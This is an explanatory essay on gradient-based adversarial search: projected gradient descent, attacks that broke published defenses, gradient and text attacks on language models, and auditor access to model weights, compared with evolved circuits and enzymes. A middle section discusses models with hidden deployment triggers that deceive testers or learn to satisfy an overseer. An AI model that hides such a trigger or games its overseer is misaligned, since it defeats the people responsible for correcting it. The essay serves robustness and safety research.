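# Gradient-Based Search for Failure Inputs in Trained Networks, Compared with Evolved Designs

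## How a gradient can be used to search for failures

Gradient-based search is a method for finding inputs on which a trained neural network fails. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and combines them with a large set of constants called weights. This fixed arithmetic produces other numbers, such as a score for each label that might fit the photograph. An automatic process called training sets the weights. Because engineers do not choose the weights individually, they cannot predict how the network will treat every input. Developers therefore have to search for failure inputs, which are inputs on which the system does something its developers have ruled out.

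Testers usually look for failures through behavioral, or black-box, testing, in which they feed the system inputs and judge it by its outputs alone. A tester with white-box access also has the weights, and can use them to calculate how much the output would change if each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and a tester who follows it can push an input toward a chosen failure instead of guessing. Researchers developed the method on malware detectors and image classifiers in the 2010s and later applied it to language models. Nobody can run the same calculation on a physical circuit or an enzyme that evolution or selection produced, which makes such designs a natural comparison.

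### One backward pass, two gradients

A function is differentiable when a small change in its input produces a roughly proportional change in its output. The ratio of the output change to the input change is the slope. Networks consist of additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear functions, each with a known slope almost everywhere. The chain rule combines these slopes into the slope of the whole network.

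Training uses the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, with respect to the weights. Each training step holds the inputs fixed and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Failure search instead holds the weights fixed and uses a gradient with respect to the input. The tester chooses a search objective, a score that represents the failure (often the same loss), and shifts the input in the direction that raises it. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that a single backward pass can compute both gradients. Anyone who can train a network therefore already has most of what they need to search it for failures.

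Their survey includes an example small enough to follow by hand, y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes and stores 0.693 for the logarithm, 10 for the product, −0.959 for the sine, and 11.652 for y. The backward pass starts at y and works toward the inputs. The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm (slope 1/2) and the product (slope 5), so its total slope is 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through the product (slope 2) and the sine term (slope −0.284), so its total slope is about 1.716. A single backward pass computes both slopes, and would still be enough if the function had a million inputs.

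The reason is that the inputs share nearly all of the work. For a network with one hidden layer and S-shaped response curves, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, give the slope for input number i as

g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

where g is the output, δₖ the value of hidden unit k, wₖ the weight from that unit to the output, and vₖᵢ the weight from input i to the unit. Only vₖᵢ differs from one input to the next. The forward pass has already computed the rest.

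In a deep network, the same reduction in computation comes from the order of multiplication, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. Each layer contributes a table of slopes, and the gradient is the product of all the tables. A calculation that starts from a single output score carries only one row of numbers backward, whereas one that starts from the inputs carries a table as wide as the input. Baydin and colleagues put the computation for the backward method at typically two to three times that of running the function once, however many inputs there are. The backward method needs more memory, since the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass.

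A tester outside the system has to measure the slopes instead, by nudging one input value, running the system again, noting the difference, and moving on to the next value. That takes about one query per value, or two for a more accurate estimate. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated the total for a standard image network whose inputs have 299 × 299 pixels in three colors. Each input has 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, and a search may need hundreds of gradients. At 20 milliseconds a query, one gradient would take about three hours. Chen and colleagues instead estimated slopes for a few pixels at a time and updated those, and their attack succeeded about as often as a leading white-box one. A tester without access to the weights can therefore still follow slopes, but each step takes far more computation.

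### Typical inputs and worst inputs

Most tests of machine learning systems measure the average error on inputs drawn from the population the system will be used on. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this expected risk with worst-case risk, the highest loss on any input that could occur. A modest random sample is enough to estimate the expected risk reliably, but it gives almost no information about the worst case. A system with a very low average error can still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input, and checking every input could take time that grows exponentially with the number of input values.

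Worst-case search looks directly for inputs that cause failures. Since nobody can search the whole input space, Uesato and colleagues use a local version, which they call adversarial risk. They find the highest loss within a small distance ε of each test input, then average these losses over the test inputs. Keeping the distance small gives the optimizer a manageable region to search and also determines what counts as a failure. If an altered photograph of a cat still clearly shows a cat, any other label is an error, and no human has to judge the result.

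The benefit of a gradient in such a search is easiest to see in a system simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each weight is either +1 or −1, and the tester may raise or lower each input by 0.01. The gradient of this score is the list of weights, so a tester who has it raises every input with weight +1 and lowers every input with weight −1. Each change adds 0.01 to the score, for a total increase of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

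A tester without the gradient might choose at random whether to raise or lower each input. About half of these changes raise the score and about half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The total change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so a typical random attempt moves the score by about 1. Even the best of a million attempts would raise it by only about 5. The gradient's advantage over a typical random attempt is the square root of the number of inputs, which is a factor of 100 here and would be about 500 for the 268,203 values of the image network above.

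Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a maximum change of ε per input, the score can move by ε·m·n, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%.

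Deeper networks show the same gap between chosen and random changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Changes found by search, with a standard deviation about one sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to zero.

The linear example does not fully explain why networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which networks were markedly less linear along the gradient direction than along random directions. Many small aligned changes can still add up to a large change in the output, but slopes computed at the starting point may not stay accurate all the way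 to the edge of the permitted region, which is a good reason to take short steps and recompute the gradient.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent is the standard procedure of that kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method for images. It runs as follows:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and fix a limit ε on how far any pixel may move. For handwritten digits Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1; for small color photographs, 8 on a scale of 255.
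2. Choose a search objective, usually the loss on the correct label.
3. Start from a random point within the limit.
4. Run the network forward, then backward, to get the slope of the objective for every pixel.
5. Move each pixel by a small fixed step, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.
6. Pull any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it, and keep every pixel within the legal brightness range. This is the projection.
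7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a set number of rounds, check whether the label is now wrong, and if it isn't, start again from another random point.

In symbols, each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where α is the step size, ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π the projection. (The procedure climbs the loss. "Descent" refers to the same movement on the loss with its sign reversed.)

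More search finds more failures. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist gradient-based attacks, then attacked it with increasing effort. A single large step left it 95.6% accurate. Forty small steps reduced that to 93.2%, a hundred steps to 91.8%, and a hundred steps from each of twenty starting points to 89.3%. The corresponding network for color photographs was 56.1% accurate after one step and 45.8% after twenty. Each figure therefore depends on the amount of search as well as on the network.

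They also checked whether the procedure was missing much. For a handful of images, they started it from 100,000 random points, and the runs ended at many different altered images with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better, but they granted that there might be isolated, much worse inputs that such methods rarely find.

### From hand-made evasions to automatic ones, 2013 to 2018

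People fooled classifiers well before they used gradients to do it. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to work on spam filters around 2004, when researchers showed that misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones could get an email through. These hand-made tricks worked against linear filters, and people came to believe that nonlinear classifiers were safer. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion they could think of, which succeeded on 0.025% of the files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the classifier's complicated nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

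The gradient gives the direction in which a classifier's score changes fastest, so an attacker can search for failures without inverting the classifier. In 2013, Biggio and his co-authors, including Šrndić and Laskov, presented a descent procedure based on this idea, with an explicit projection step, and used it to get malicious PDFs past nonlinear detectors. They also showed that the attacker doesn't need the target's weights, because an attack computed on a surrogate model, a differentiable stand-in trained on similar data, often worked on the original. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to show that PDF detectors of a kind they had thought robust were also vulnerable.

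Szegedy's group developed almost the same technique in the same year, but not for security. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see what a network had learned, and expected that changing its label for an image would require visible changes to the object or background. The changes they found were nearly invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues then reduced the computation to one backward pass and one step, which was enough to make a strong digit classifier misread 89.4% of the altered images.

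Many proposed defenses followed, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven resisted attack mainly by spoiling the gradient. Some put a step with no usable slope in front of the network, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the slopes became too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues found a way around each method. When a defense cleaned up the image with a non-differentiable filter, for instance, they ran the filter normally on the forward pass but treated it as doing nothing on the backward pass, since its output closely resembled its input. The resulting slopes were slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. The attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. Mądry's defense,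 which trains the network on the failures that the search finds, did hold up as claimed.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that algorithms that need little computation, such as projected gradient descent, broke image defenses far more effectively than any human could. They regard this as unusual, since the best attacks in most of computer security come from human ingenuity. Their judgment is based on experience rather than a direct contest, and the PDF case is the closest thing to a measured comparison. The attacks also still depended on people. A researcher studied each defense, chose the objective and repaired the gradient, while the algorithm adjusted thousands of numbers at once, which people do badly.

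### Text, features and activations

Images suit this kind of search because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list, so its text can change only by whole tokens. But the model converts each token into a list of numbers and computes further lists from it, layer after layer. These internal numbers, called activations, can change by tiny amounts. A tester can apply the gradient in three places.

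The gradient of the model's output can be computed with respect to the numbers that represent each token of the input text, but a small step along it usually lands on numbers that match no token. Biggio and colleagues had already met this problem with malware features that take only certain values, where gradient descent passes through points that correspond to no possible file. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists several workarounds for text. One family, which includes the widely used greedy coordinate gradient method, uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to try, then tests them.

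*Inputs that activate a feature.* A feature is a unit inside the network, or a combination of units, that responds to some pattern in the input. A tester can follow the gradient of the feature's activation to construct a maximally activating input, an example of what the feature responds to most. This input is evidence of what the network has learned, but it is evidence of a failure only if the feature turns out to cause one. Such examples also need to be interpreted with caution, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the real images that most activated a given unit had an obvious theme, but the images that most activated random mixtures of units had equally obvious themes.

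The tester can alter the network's activations, the numbers in the middle of its computation, instead of its input. This is called a latent perturbation. Activations vary continuously, so the procedure for images works on language models with little change, and the backward pass is shorter because it stops partway through the network. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find at this level, where the network represents concepts more abstractly. Developers also use latent perturbations in training, a method called latent adversarial training. The drawback is that an altered activation may not correspond to any text that someone could type.

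None of the three is directly available for an evolved design, meaning a circuit, program, molecule or organism produced by variation and selection, without a designer working out how its parts should fit together. One example is the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s. A backward pass needs a complete list of the operations that turned input into output, along with the slope of each, and a physical object comes with no such list. A tester can instead perturb the object and measure its response, or fit a surrogate model to the measurements and differentiate the model.

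### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

Anyone can verify a failure input by running the system on it and watching it fail. A latent perturbation shows only that the network fails when somebody alters its activations in that way. Finding no failure input proves much less than finding one. Athalye and colleagues explain that one working attack refutes a defender's claim of robustness, while supporting the claim requires showing that no attack can work.

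Uesato and colleagues point out that any one search finds only some of a model's failures, so the risk it measures is a lower bound on the true adversarial risk. They call the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that search, and it can be very large. They used a method that needs no computed gradient to attack a defense for photographs that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation. The method nudges all the pixels at once in random patterns, estimates slopes from how the output responds, and averages them. It found failures that the earlier searches had missed, reducing accuracy to zero on this defense and from 75% to under 10% on another.

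Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a gradient search is underperforming: one large step works better than many small ones, attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them, random sampling finds failures that the search missed, or allowing a larger change to the input does not make the search succeed more often. Even a search that shows none of these signs may be too weak. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most papers proposing defenses were quickly shown to be wrong by other researchers, and blamed much of this on the difficulty of evaluation. Proving that a region contains no failures requires formal verification, which bounds the loss over every permitted input at once.

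## Three views of what the search is worth

A developer or auditor who cannot get a formal proof must decide how much to rely on searching for failures and what kind of search to run. Researchers have given three answers. Some want testers to have the model's weights, because gradients lead to failures that nobody without the weights would think to look for. Others think it is better to test language models with ordinary text, written by people or other models. A few doubt that finding individual inputs, by any method, can ever show that a model is safe.

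### The case for white-box search

Casper and colleagues make the fullest case for giving testers access to the weights. They classify testers by how much of a system each can access, because that determines which searches a tester can run.

| Access | What the tester gets | Searches it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the tester's choice | Handwritten attacks, searches without gradients, attacks carried over from another model |
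| Gray-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token | Searches guided by those numbers |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no way to copy the weights | Gradient search, latent perturbations, further training |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same searches, on the tester's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | None directly, though it helps a tester decide what to look for |

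Casper and colleagues argue that many attacks from outside are roundabout versions of white-box ones. In a transfer attack, the tester computes a failure input on a model whose weights are public and then tries it on the closed model. In a query-based attack, the tester uses many queries to estimate the gradient, which someone with the weights could compute exactly in one backward pass. On this argument, an auditor without the weights does the same job as the developer, but more slowly and less accurately. They think white-box audits are worth having even for a system that the public can reach only through queries.

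The argument covers many black-box attacks but not all, since a person who talks a chatbot into breaking its rules isn't approximating a gradient. Casper and colleagues grant that human-written prompts, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are all competitive ways to attack language models. For these models they rely more on a second argument, about anomalous failures, which occur on inputs that look nothing like a normal test case.

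A language model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box tester's results depend on guesses about which ones are relevant. If the model fails on a string of tokens that looks like gibberish, a person or program that writes only sensible sentences will almost certainly never find that failure. A gradient can lead to such a string because it comes from the model's weights and doesn't depend on what the tester finds plausible. Casper and colleagues therefore present the two kinds of search as complements, and suggest using the result of one as the starting point for the other.

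This is a good argument that gradient search finds *different* failures. Whether they matter depends on who uses the system. Ordinary users don't type gibberish, but an attacker might, and a transfer attack can give them such a string without access to the target's weights.

White-box access also offers some evidence that a failure is absent, which queries alone can't easily provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can only collect conversations with conservative and liberal users and look for pandering, while a white-box tester can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are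 imperfect.

### Who can compute the gradient

Anyone with enough hardware, including attackers, can compute gradients for a model with downloadable weights. For a closed model, the developer has this advantage. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) reported that developers did most of the testing of closed models themselves and gave outside auditors little more than the ability to send queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that outside access still often stops at queries, that developers decide who gets more, and that access to model internals is "highly limited".

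Researchers define the levels of access slightly differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts further training of the model as gray-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve it for the white-box levels. Gradients require some form of white-box access under both schemes.

Developers have reason to guard their weights, since theft would expose trade secrets and could enable misuse. Casper and colleagues respond that an auditor can run a gradient search without holding the weights. The developer could offer an interface through which auditors submit computations to run on its servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and send them to be run on the real one, or work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.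 The interface is the least settled of these options, because some seemingly harmless outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires otherwise. Six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). However, a company can hire an auditor without giving it access to gradients. Until developers provide that access, they will be the best equipped to find their closed models' failures, while also having the most to lose from publishing them.

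### The case for testing in ordinary text

Nasr and colleagues think researchers brought the wrong habits from images to language. Gradient attacks had worked so well on image classifiers that researchers built similar ones for language models and expected similar success. These attacks were slow, used a lot of computation and needed a lot of tuning. Greedy coordinate gradient, the best-known method, runs the model 512 times in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 times in total, to find a suffix of just 20 tokens.

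Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend searching in text directly. They attribute the difficulty to the input space, which is vast and discrete, and in which a small change of wording can shift a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably.

Such a search is a loop. A person or a second language model proposes prompts, the tester runs them on the target and scores the replies, and the best prompts shape the next round. The second model can be trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that score well, or asked to rewrite the most successful prompts so far, as in a genetic algorithm. No version of this loop needs the target's weights. A person or a language model can also use information that a gradient doesn't provide, such as what the words mean, how a particular defense works, and what sort of story might get around it.

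This recommendation reflects Nasr and colleagues' view that testing a defended language model is closer to ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for one specific target, than to research on image classifiers. That research had strong optimizers and clear definitions of failure, whereas with language models even deciding whether an attack has worked takes judgment. Testers often leave the scoring to another model. An attack can fool the scorer as well as the target, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Their main evidence is the results of trying these methods on 12 published defenses. They limit the claim to the present and would like to see better automated attacks.

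Cen and Alur (2024) reach a related conclusion in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* by considering what auditors need. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the finished model. The same data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so only the finished model gives firm evidence about its own behavior. They argue that auditors should at least be able to query it. They liken querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to also being able to inspect every component of the car.

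In their account, querying exposes few trade secrets, works before release, and lets the auditor try situations that haven't come up yet. The auditor can also keep using the same test when the developer changes the model's internals, whereas a specialist may need to rework a gradient attack for each new design, as Athalye and colleagues did for one image defense after another. Querying suits AI systems better than people because software can answer the same questions as often as the auditor likes. To audit a company's human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to gather them all, give them test applications and trust them to behave as they normally do.

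Cen and Alur say the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This is true of failures. If an auditor sends the deployed system a message that a user could send, and the system gives a forbidden answer, the failure can happen in use. A failure caused by a latent perturbation might not.

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases can make a system behave well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur themselves say that one of the problems still to solve is making sure that evidence from an audit reflects the deployed system. They also say that black-box access is the minimum and will not always be enough.

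Their statistical framework makes the limit precise. An auditor who cares about the worst case wants to know whether

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, taken over all x in S,

is zero or less. Here f is the system, S the set of inputs that the rule covers, ℓ a measure of harm, and η the most harm that the rule allows. If the law presumes that the system complies, the auditor needs one input with harm above η to overturn the presumption, and search is a natural way to look for it. If the law presumes the opposite, the developer has to show that *no* input in S goes above η. When S is too large to check in full, no number of queries can establish that without further assumptions about the system.

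### The case against relying on concrete inputs

Some alignment researchers start from that last problem. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) works through a proposal by Paul Christiano. They worry that a capable model could perform well in training and then do something terrible on an input it meets later. They want the model to behave *acceptably* on every input, which is a much lower bar than behaving well, since honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable. Christiano wants a definition of acceptability that wouldn't make a hard task much harder. He also wants it to be one where people could be content with a model that always met it and earned a high average reward.

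Ordinary testing gives only weak assurance. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on n test inputs and then handles m inputs in use. Hubinger shows that the chance of at least one unacceptable act in use is m/(m + n + 1), if all the inputs come independently from the same source and the tester starts with no idea of the failure rate (a uniform prior). For a million clean tests followed by a million uses, that chance is about one half. To reduce it to 0.1%, the tester would need about a thousand test inputs for every input in use.

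Even this calculation fails if a model is deliberately hiding something, because the model can look for signs that it is no longer being tested. Hubinger's example, which he credits to Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that nobody had factored when he wrote. A model that misbehaved only on seeing the factors would pass every test, because no tester could write the triggering input. A gradient wouldn't help, since finding that input means factoring the number. But someone might publish the factors one day, and the model would then receive them as input in use. More generally, a model could misbehave only under a condition that is easy for it to check but hard for testers to satisfy.

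Hubinger also suggested a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a trigger. In 2019, no tester could have built that input or shown that it could exist.

To get around the difficulty, Christiano proposes searching for *descriptions* of inputs, which he calls pseudo-inputs. A tester can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. The tester or an adversary model proposes a description, and an overseer judges whether the model being tested would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit it. The developer then trains the model to avoid the problem. This method is called "relaxed" adversarial training because the adversary no longer has to produce the input.

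Christiano sets two conditions on the descriptions:

- It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
- If the model does behave unacceptably on some description, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

Allowing broad descriptions makes the adversary's job easier, but it can also make it impossible for the model to behave acceptably. For example, the adversary could propose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". No model can be acceptable on those inputs, because the description already includes the failure. Christiano would therefore restrict which descriptions the adversary may use.

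Hubinger replaces the restriction with a weighting. He approximates the chance of unacceptable behavior on an input in deployment as

P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable | α),

where α is a description and both probabilities refer to inputs that the model will meet in deployment. Suppose that one input in ten million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the model would misbehave on 90% of those. The product is 9 in 100 million, or about 90 failures in a billion inputs. A far-fetched description now does little harm, because its low probability shrinks the product.

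The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure. It can never exceed the true failure rate, and it equals that rate when the description covers every failing input. Even a useless description can meet that condition. "Any input" has a probability of 1, but the other factor is then as hard to estimate as the failure rate itself. With "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", the first factor is the one that is hard to estimate. Hubinger accepts this, and says that either the adversary must find an informative description or the overseer must do the hard estimating. He still considers an adversary useful because the tester can require descriptions in a form that is easy to check, and can train the adversary by rewarding it for describing inputs that are likely to cause failure.

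The overseer in this scheme is a strengthened version of the model, with people involved at first. It has to judge how the model would act on inputs that neither the overseer nor the model can produce. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible, because a condition the model can't detect can't affect its behavior. The overseer can ignore such conditions, and should be able to identify every condition that the weaker model can.

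To use that knowledge, though, the overseer must be able to read the model's internal workings. An overseer that starts out doubtful will rightly stay doubtful about a model it can't read, so rejecting bad models may not be the hardest part. Hubinger thinks it is more important that developers can find a capable model transparent enough to convince the overseer that it is safe. If no method can provide such transparency, he sees little chance of the proposal working.

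One reader objected in the comments that the adversary has a harder task than the model. The adversary has to propose a situation in which the model will misbehave, while the model only has to recognize that situation when it occurs, and in computer science proposing a solution is usually much harder than checking one. The model might not even be able to predict what would trigger its misbehavior.

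After talking to Hubinger, the same reader replied that a model set to behave badly in a particular situation must already represent that situation internally. An adversary that can read the model therefore doesn't have to propose the situation, only find it. The reply does not cover one kind of case that Hubinger had discussed in the post, in which a model has no harmful plan now but comes to behave badly after learning something new or thinking for longer. The adversary would then have no plan to find, and the reader left open how serious this gap is.

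Another commenter worried about using the overseer's verdict in training at all, since a model could learn to satisfy the overseer and become harder to catch. Hubinger replied that he hoped the verdict would only have to be reliable before a model becomes deceptive, and that developers could use it to keep the model from becoming deceptive.

The definition of a pseudo-input does not involve gradients. The closest thing gradient-based search can find is a latent perturbation, a change to the network's activations that stands in for an input, so nobody has to write the input itself. Latent adversarial training uses these perturbations instead of descriptions of inputs.

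### Where the views part

How much each position is worth depends on matters of fact, and people who hold the same general view can disagree about them.

1. *Is gradient search peculiar to trained networks?* The weights are valuable only if a tester without them is much worse off. Evolved circuits, enzymes and brains show how far people can get by measuring a system that nobody can differentiate.
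2. *Do gradients help when the input is made of words?* Casper and colleagues count gradient methods for text among the best available, while Nasr and colleagues would usually start with something else.
3. *Which search finds more failures in open-ended behavior?* Human and AI attackers may beat gradients outright, or each method may find failures that the others miss.
4. *Can a failure found inside the network occur in use?* If altered activations rarely match anything that real text produces, latent perturbations lose much of their value as evidence, though they may still be useful in training.
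5. *Can any search find a rare or hidden trigger?* Christiano and Hubinger expect searches for concrete inputs to miss some of the worst ones. How often that happens depends on whether real triggers resemble the factors of RSA-2048 or leave traces that a gradient can follow.

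## Whether evolved circuits, enzymes and brains lack gradient search

Researchers can use gradient search on many evolved designs by fitting a differentiable model to almost anything they can measure and searching the model instead. This makes testing enzymes, programs, antennas and brains less dependent on trial and error. Anyone testing the best-known evolved circuit has to rely almost entirely on trial and error.

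### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented the circuit at a conference in 1996 and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in memory. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson let the search use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells, with no clock and no external timing parts. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods roughly 100,000 times longer than that, which many people thought couldn't be done.

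A genetic algorithm started from 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure the corner. It loaded each setting onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the setting by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best setting went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 came from recombining and mutating the better ones. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations required about 250,000 physical tests over two to three weeks. The final circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

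The 1,800 bits don't fully determine what this circuit does, so having them doesn't give full white-box access to it. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program pick a cell at random, fix its output at a constant value, rerun the test, and release the cell if the score had dropped. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

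Even this search missed some cells in one corner. The test couldn't detect the loss when the program held any one of them constant, but the loss was plain when it held them all constant. Thompson had to finish the job by hand, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time in case a stray spike appeared. A backward pass through a network doesn't have this problem, because it computes a tiny slope as a tiny number.

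Thompson also found the circuit's failures by trying things. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range the chip had been exposed to during evolution. He then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0 °C the output kept dropping briefly to 0 volts when it should have stayed at 5, and at 23.5 °C it made the opposite mistake. When he loaded the same bits onto a different part of the chip, the score fell by about 7%.

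Thompson and a colleague later tried to work out how the circuit told the tones apart. They simulated it with many different time delays and stray capacitances and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked. On the original chip, all activity stopped within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, yet the circuit still responded correctly to how long the input had stayed high. They guessed that some unknown capacitance was slowly charging in the meantime, but couldn't confirm it. A gradient computed through their simulation would have been exact for the simulated circuit, but that circuit couldn't do the task.

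The analysis showed that the whole circuit returned to the same stable state each time the input went high, so a fault that built up slowly over days of use was very unlikely. Testing could not have given this assurance, and the analysis did not need a gradient to provide it.

A gradient would also have added less here than one might expect, because a tester might vary only a few conditions, such as frequency, temperature and supply voltage, and sweeping through each in turn isn't hard. Thompson swept the input from 0.625 to 31.25 kHz and found the output steady above 4.5 kHz and below 1.6 kHz. A gradient helps more as the number of inputs grows. If a tester shaped the waveform freely with 1,000 separately adjustable voltages, measuring all the slopes once would take about 83 minutes at five seconds a test, and noise would hide the smaller slopes.

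Other evolved circuits have also been hard to understand. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) cites an experiment in evolving oscillators, in which researchers reported that later analysis often failed to explain even the designs that followed the rules.

### Enzymes, programs and antennas

In directed evolution, chemists improve an enzyme by mutating its gene, having cells produce the variants, measuring how well each one works, and carrying the best into the next round. The finished enzyme might fail by no longer working in a certain solvent or by acting on the wrong molecule. Testing for such a failure requires an assay, a laboratory measurement that uses up material and gives a slightly different reading each time. The chemist knows the enzyme's full sequence, much as Thompson knew his 1,800 bits, but the sequence affects the result only through folding and chemistry, and nobody can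 compute gradients backward through those processes.

A tester can easily rerun an evolved program and get exactly the same result, provided the random seed stays the same. But the program's output usually has no useful gradient. If a program returns one value when x is above 3 and another when x is below, its output is flat on both sides and jumps at 3. The tester can still do white-box search without a gradient, because the source code is available. In symbolic execution, for example, a tool treats each branch as a condition on the input and solves for an input that reaches it. Some evolved programs are differentiable, since people often use evolution to find formulas, and a backward pass can compute the gradient of a formula built from sums, products and sines.

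Engineers evolve antennas mostly in simulators, which calculate the field around a bent wire. NASA flew an evolved antenna on its Space Technology 5 satellites in 2006. The field changes smoothly with the lengths and angles of the wire, so a simulator can in principle compute gradients, whether or not the designers use them. On a real spacecraft, nearby metal also affects the field, and if the simulator leaves that metal out, engineers can find its effect only by measuring it.

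| System under test | Cost of one query | Exactly repeatable? | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | One forward pass, often milliseconds | Yes, with the same software, hardware and random seed | Exact apart from rounding, in one backward pass |
| Thompson's circuit | Five seconds on the chip | No | None, though a tester can measure slopes one at a time |
| Enzyme | One laboratory assay | No | None, except through a model of the assay results |
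| Evolved program | Usually very little computation | Yes, with the same random seed | Usually none, but an evolved formula has one |
| Evolved antenna | One simulator run, or one measurement after construction | In the simulator only | Possible in the simulator, not on the antenna itself |

A backward pass needs a complete description of the system and usable slopes, and an evolved system can have both. If a genetic algorithm had chosen the weights of an ordinary image classifier, a tester could differentiate it as easily as any other. Programs often lack usable slopes, while enzymes and Thompson's circuit lack a complete description.

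### Driving neurons with and without gradients

Brains lack the description too, since current technology can't supply their connections and weights, as Xiao and Kreiman (2019) point out in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*. Neuroscientists still want to find the image that makes a given neuron fire most. That image isn't a failure input, but finding it is much the same search problem, and researchers have solved it both with and without gradients.

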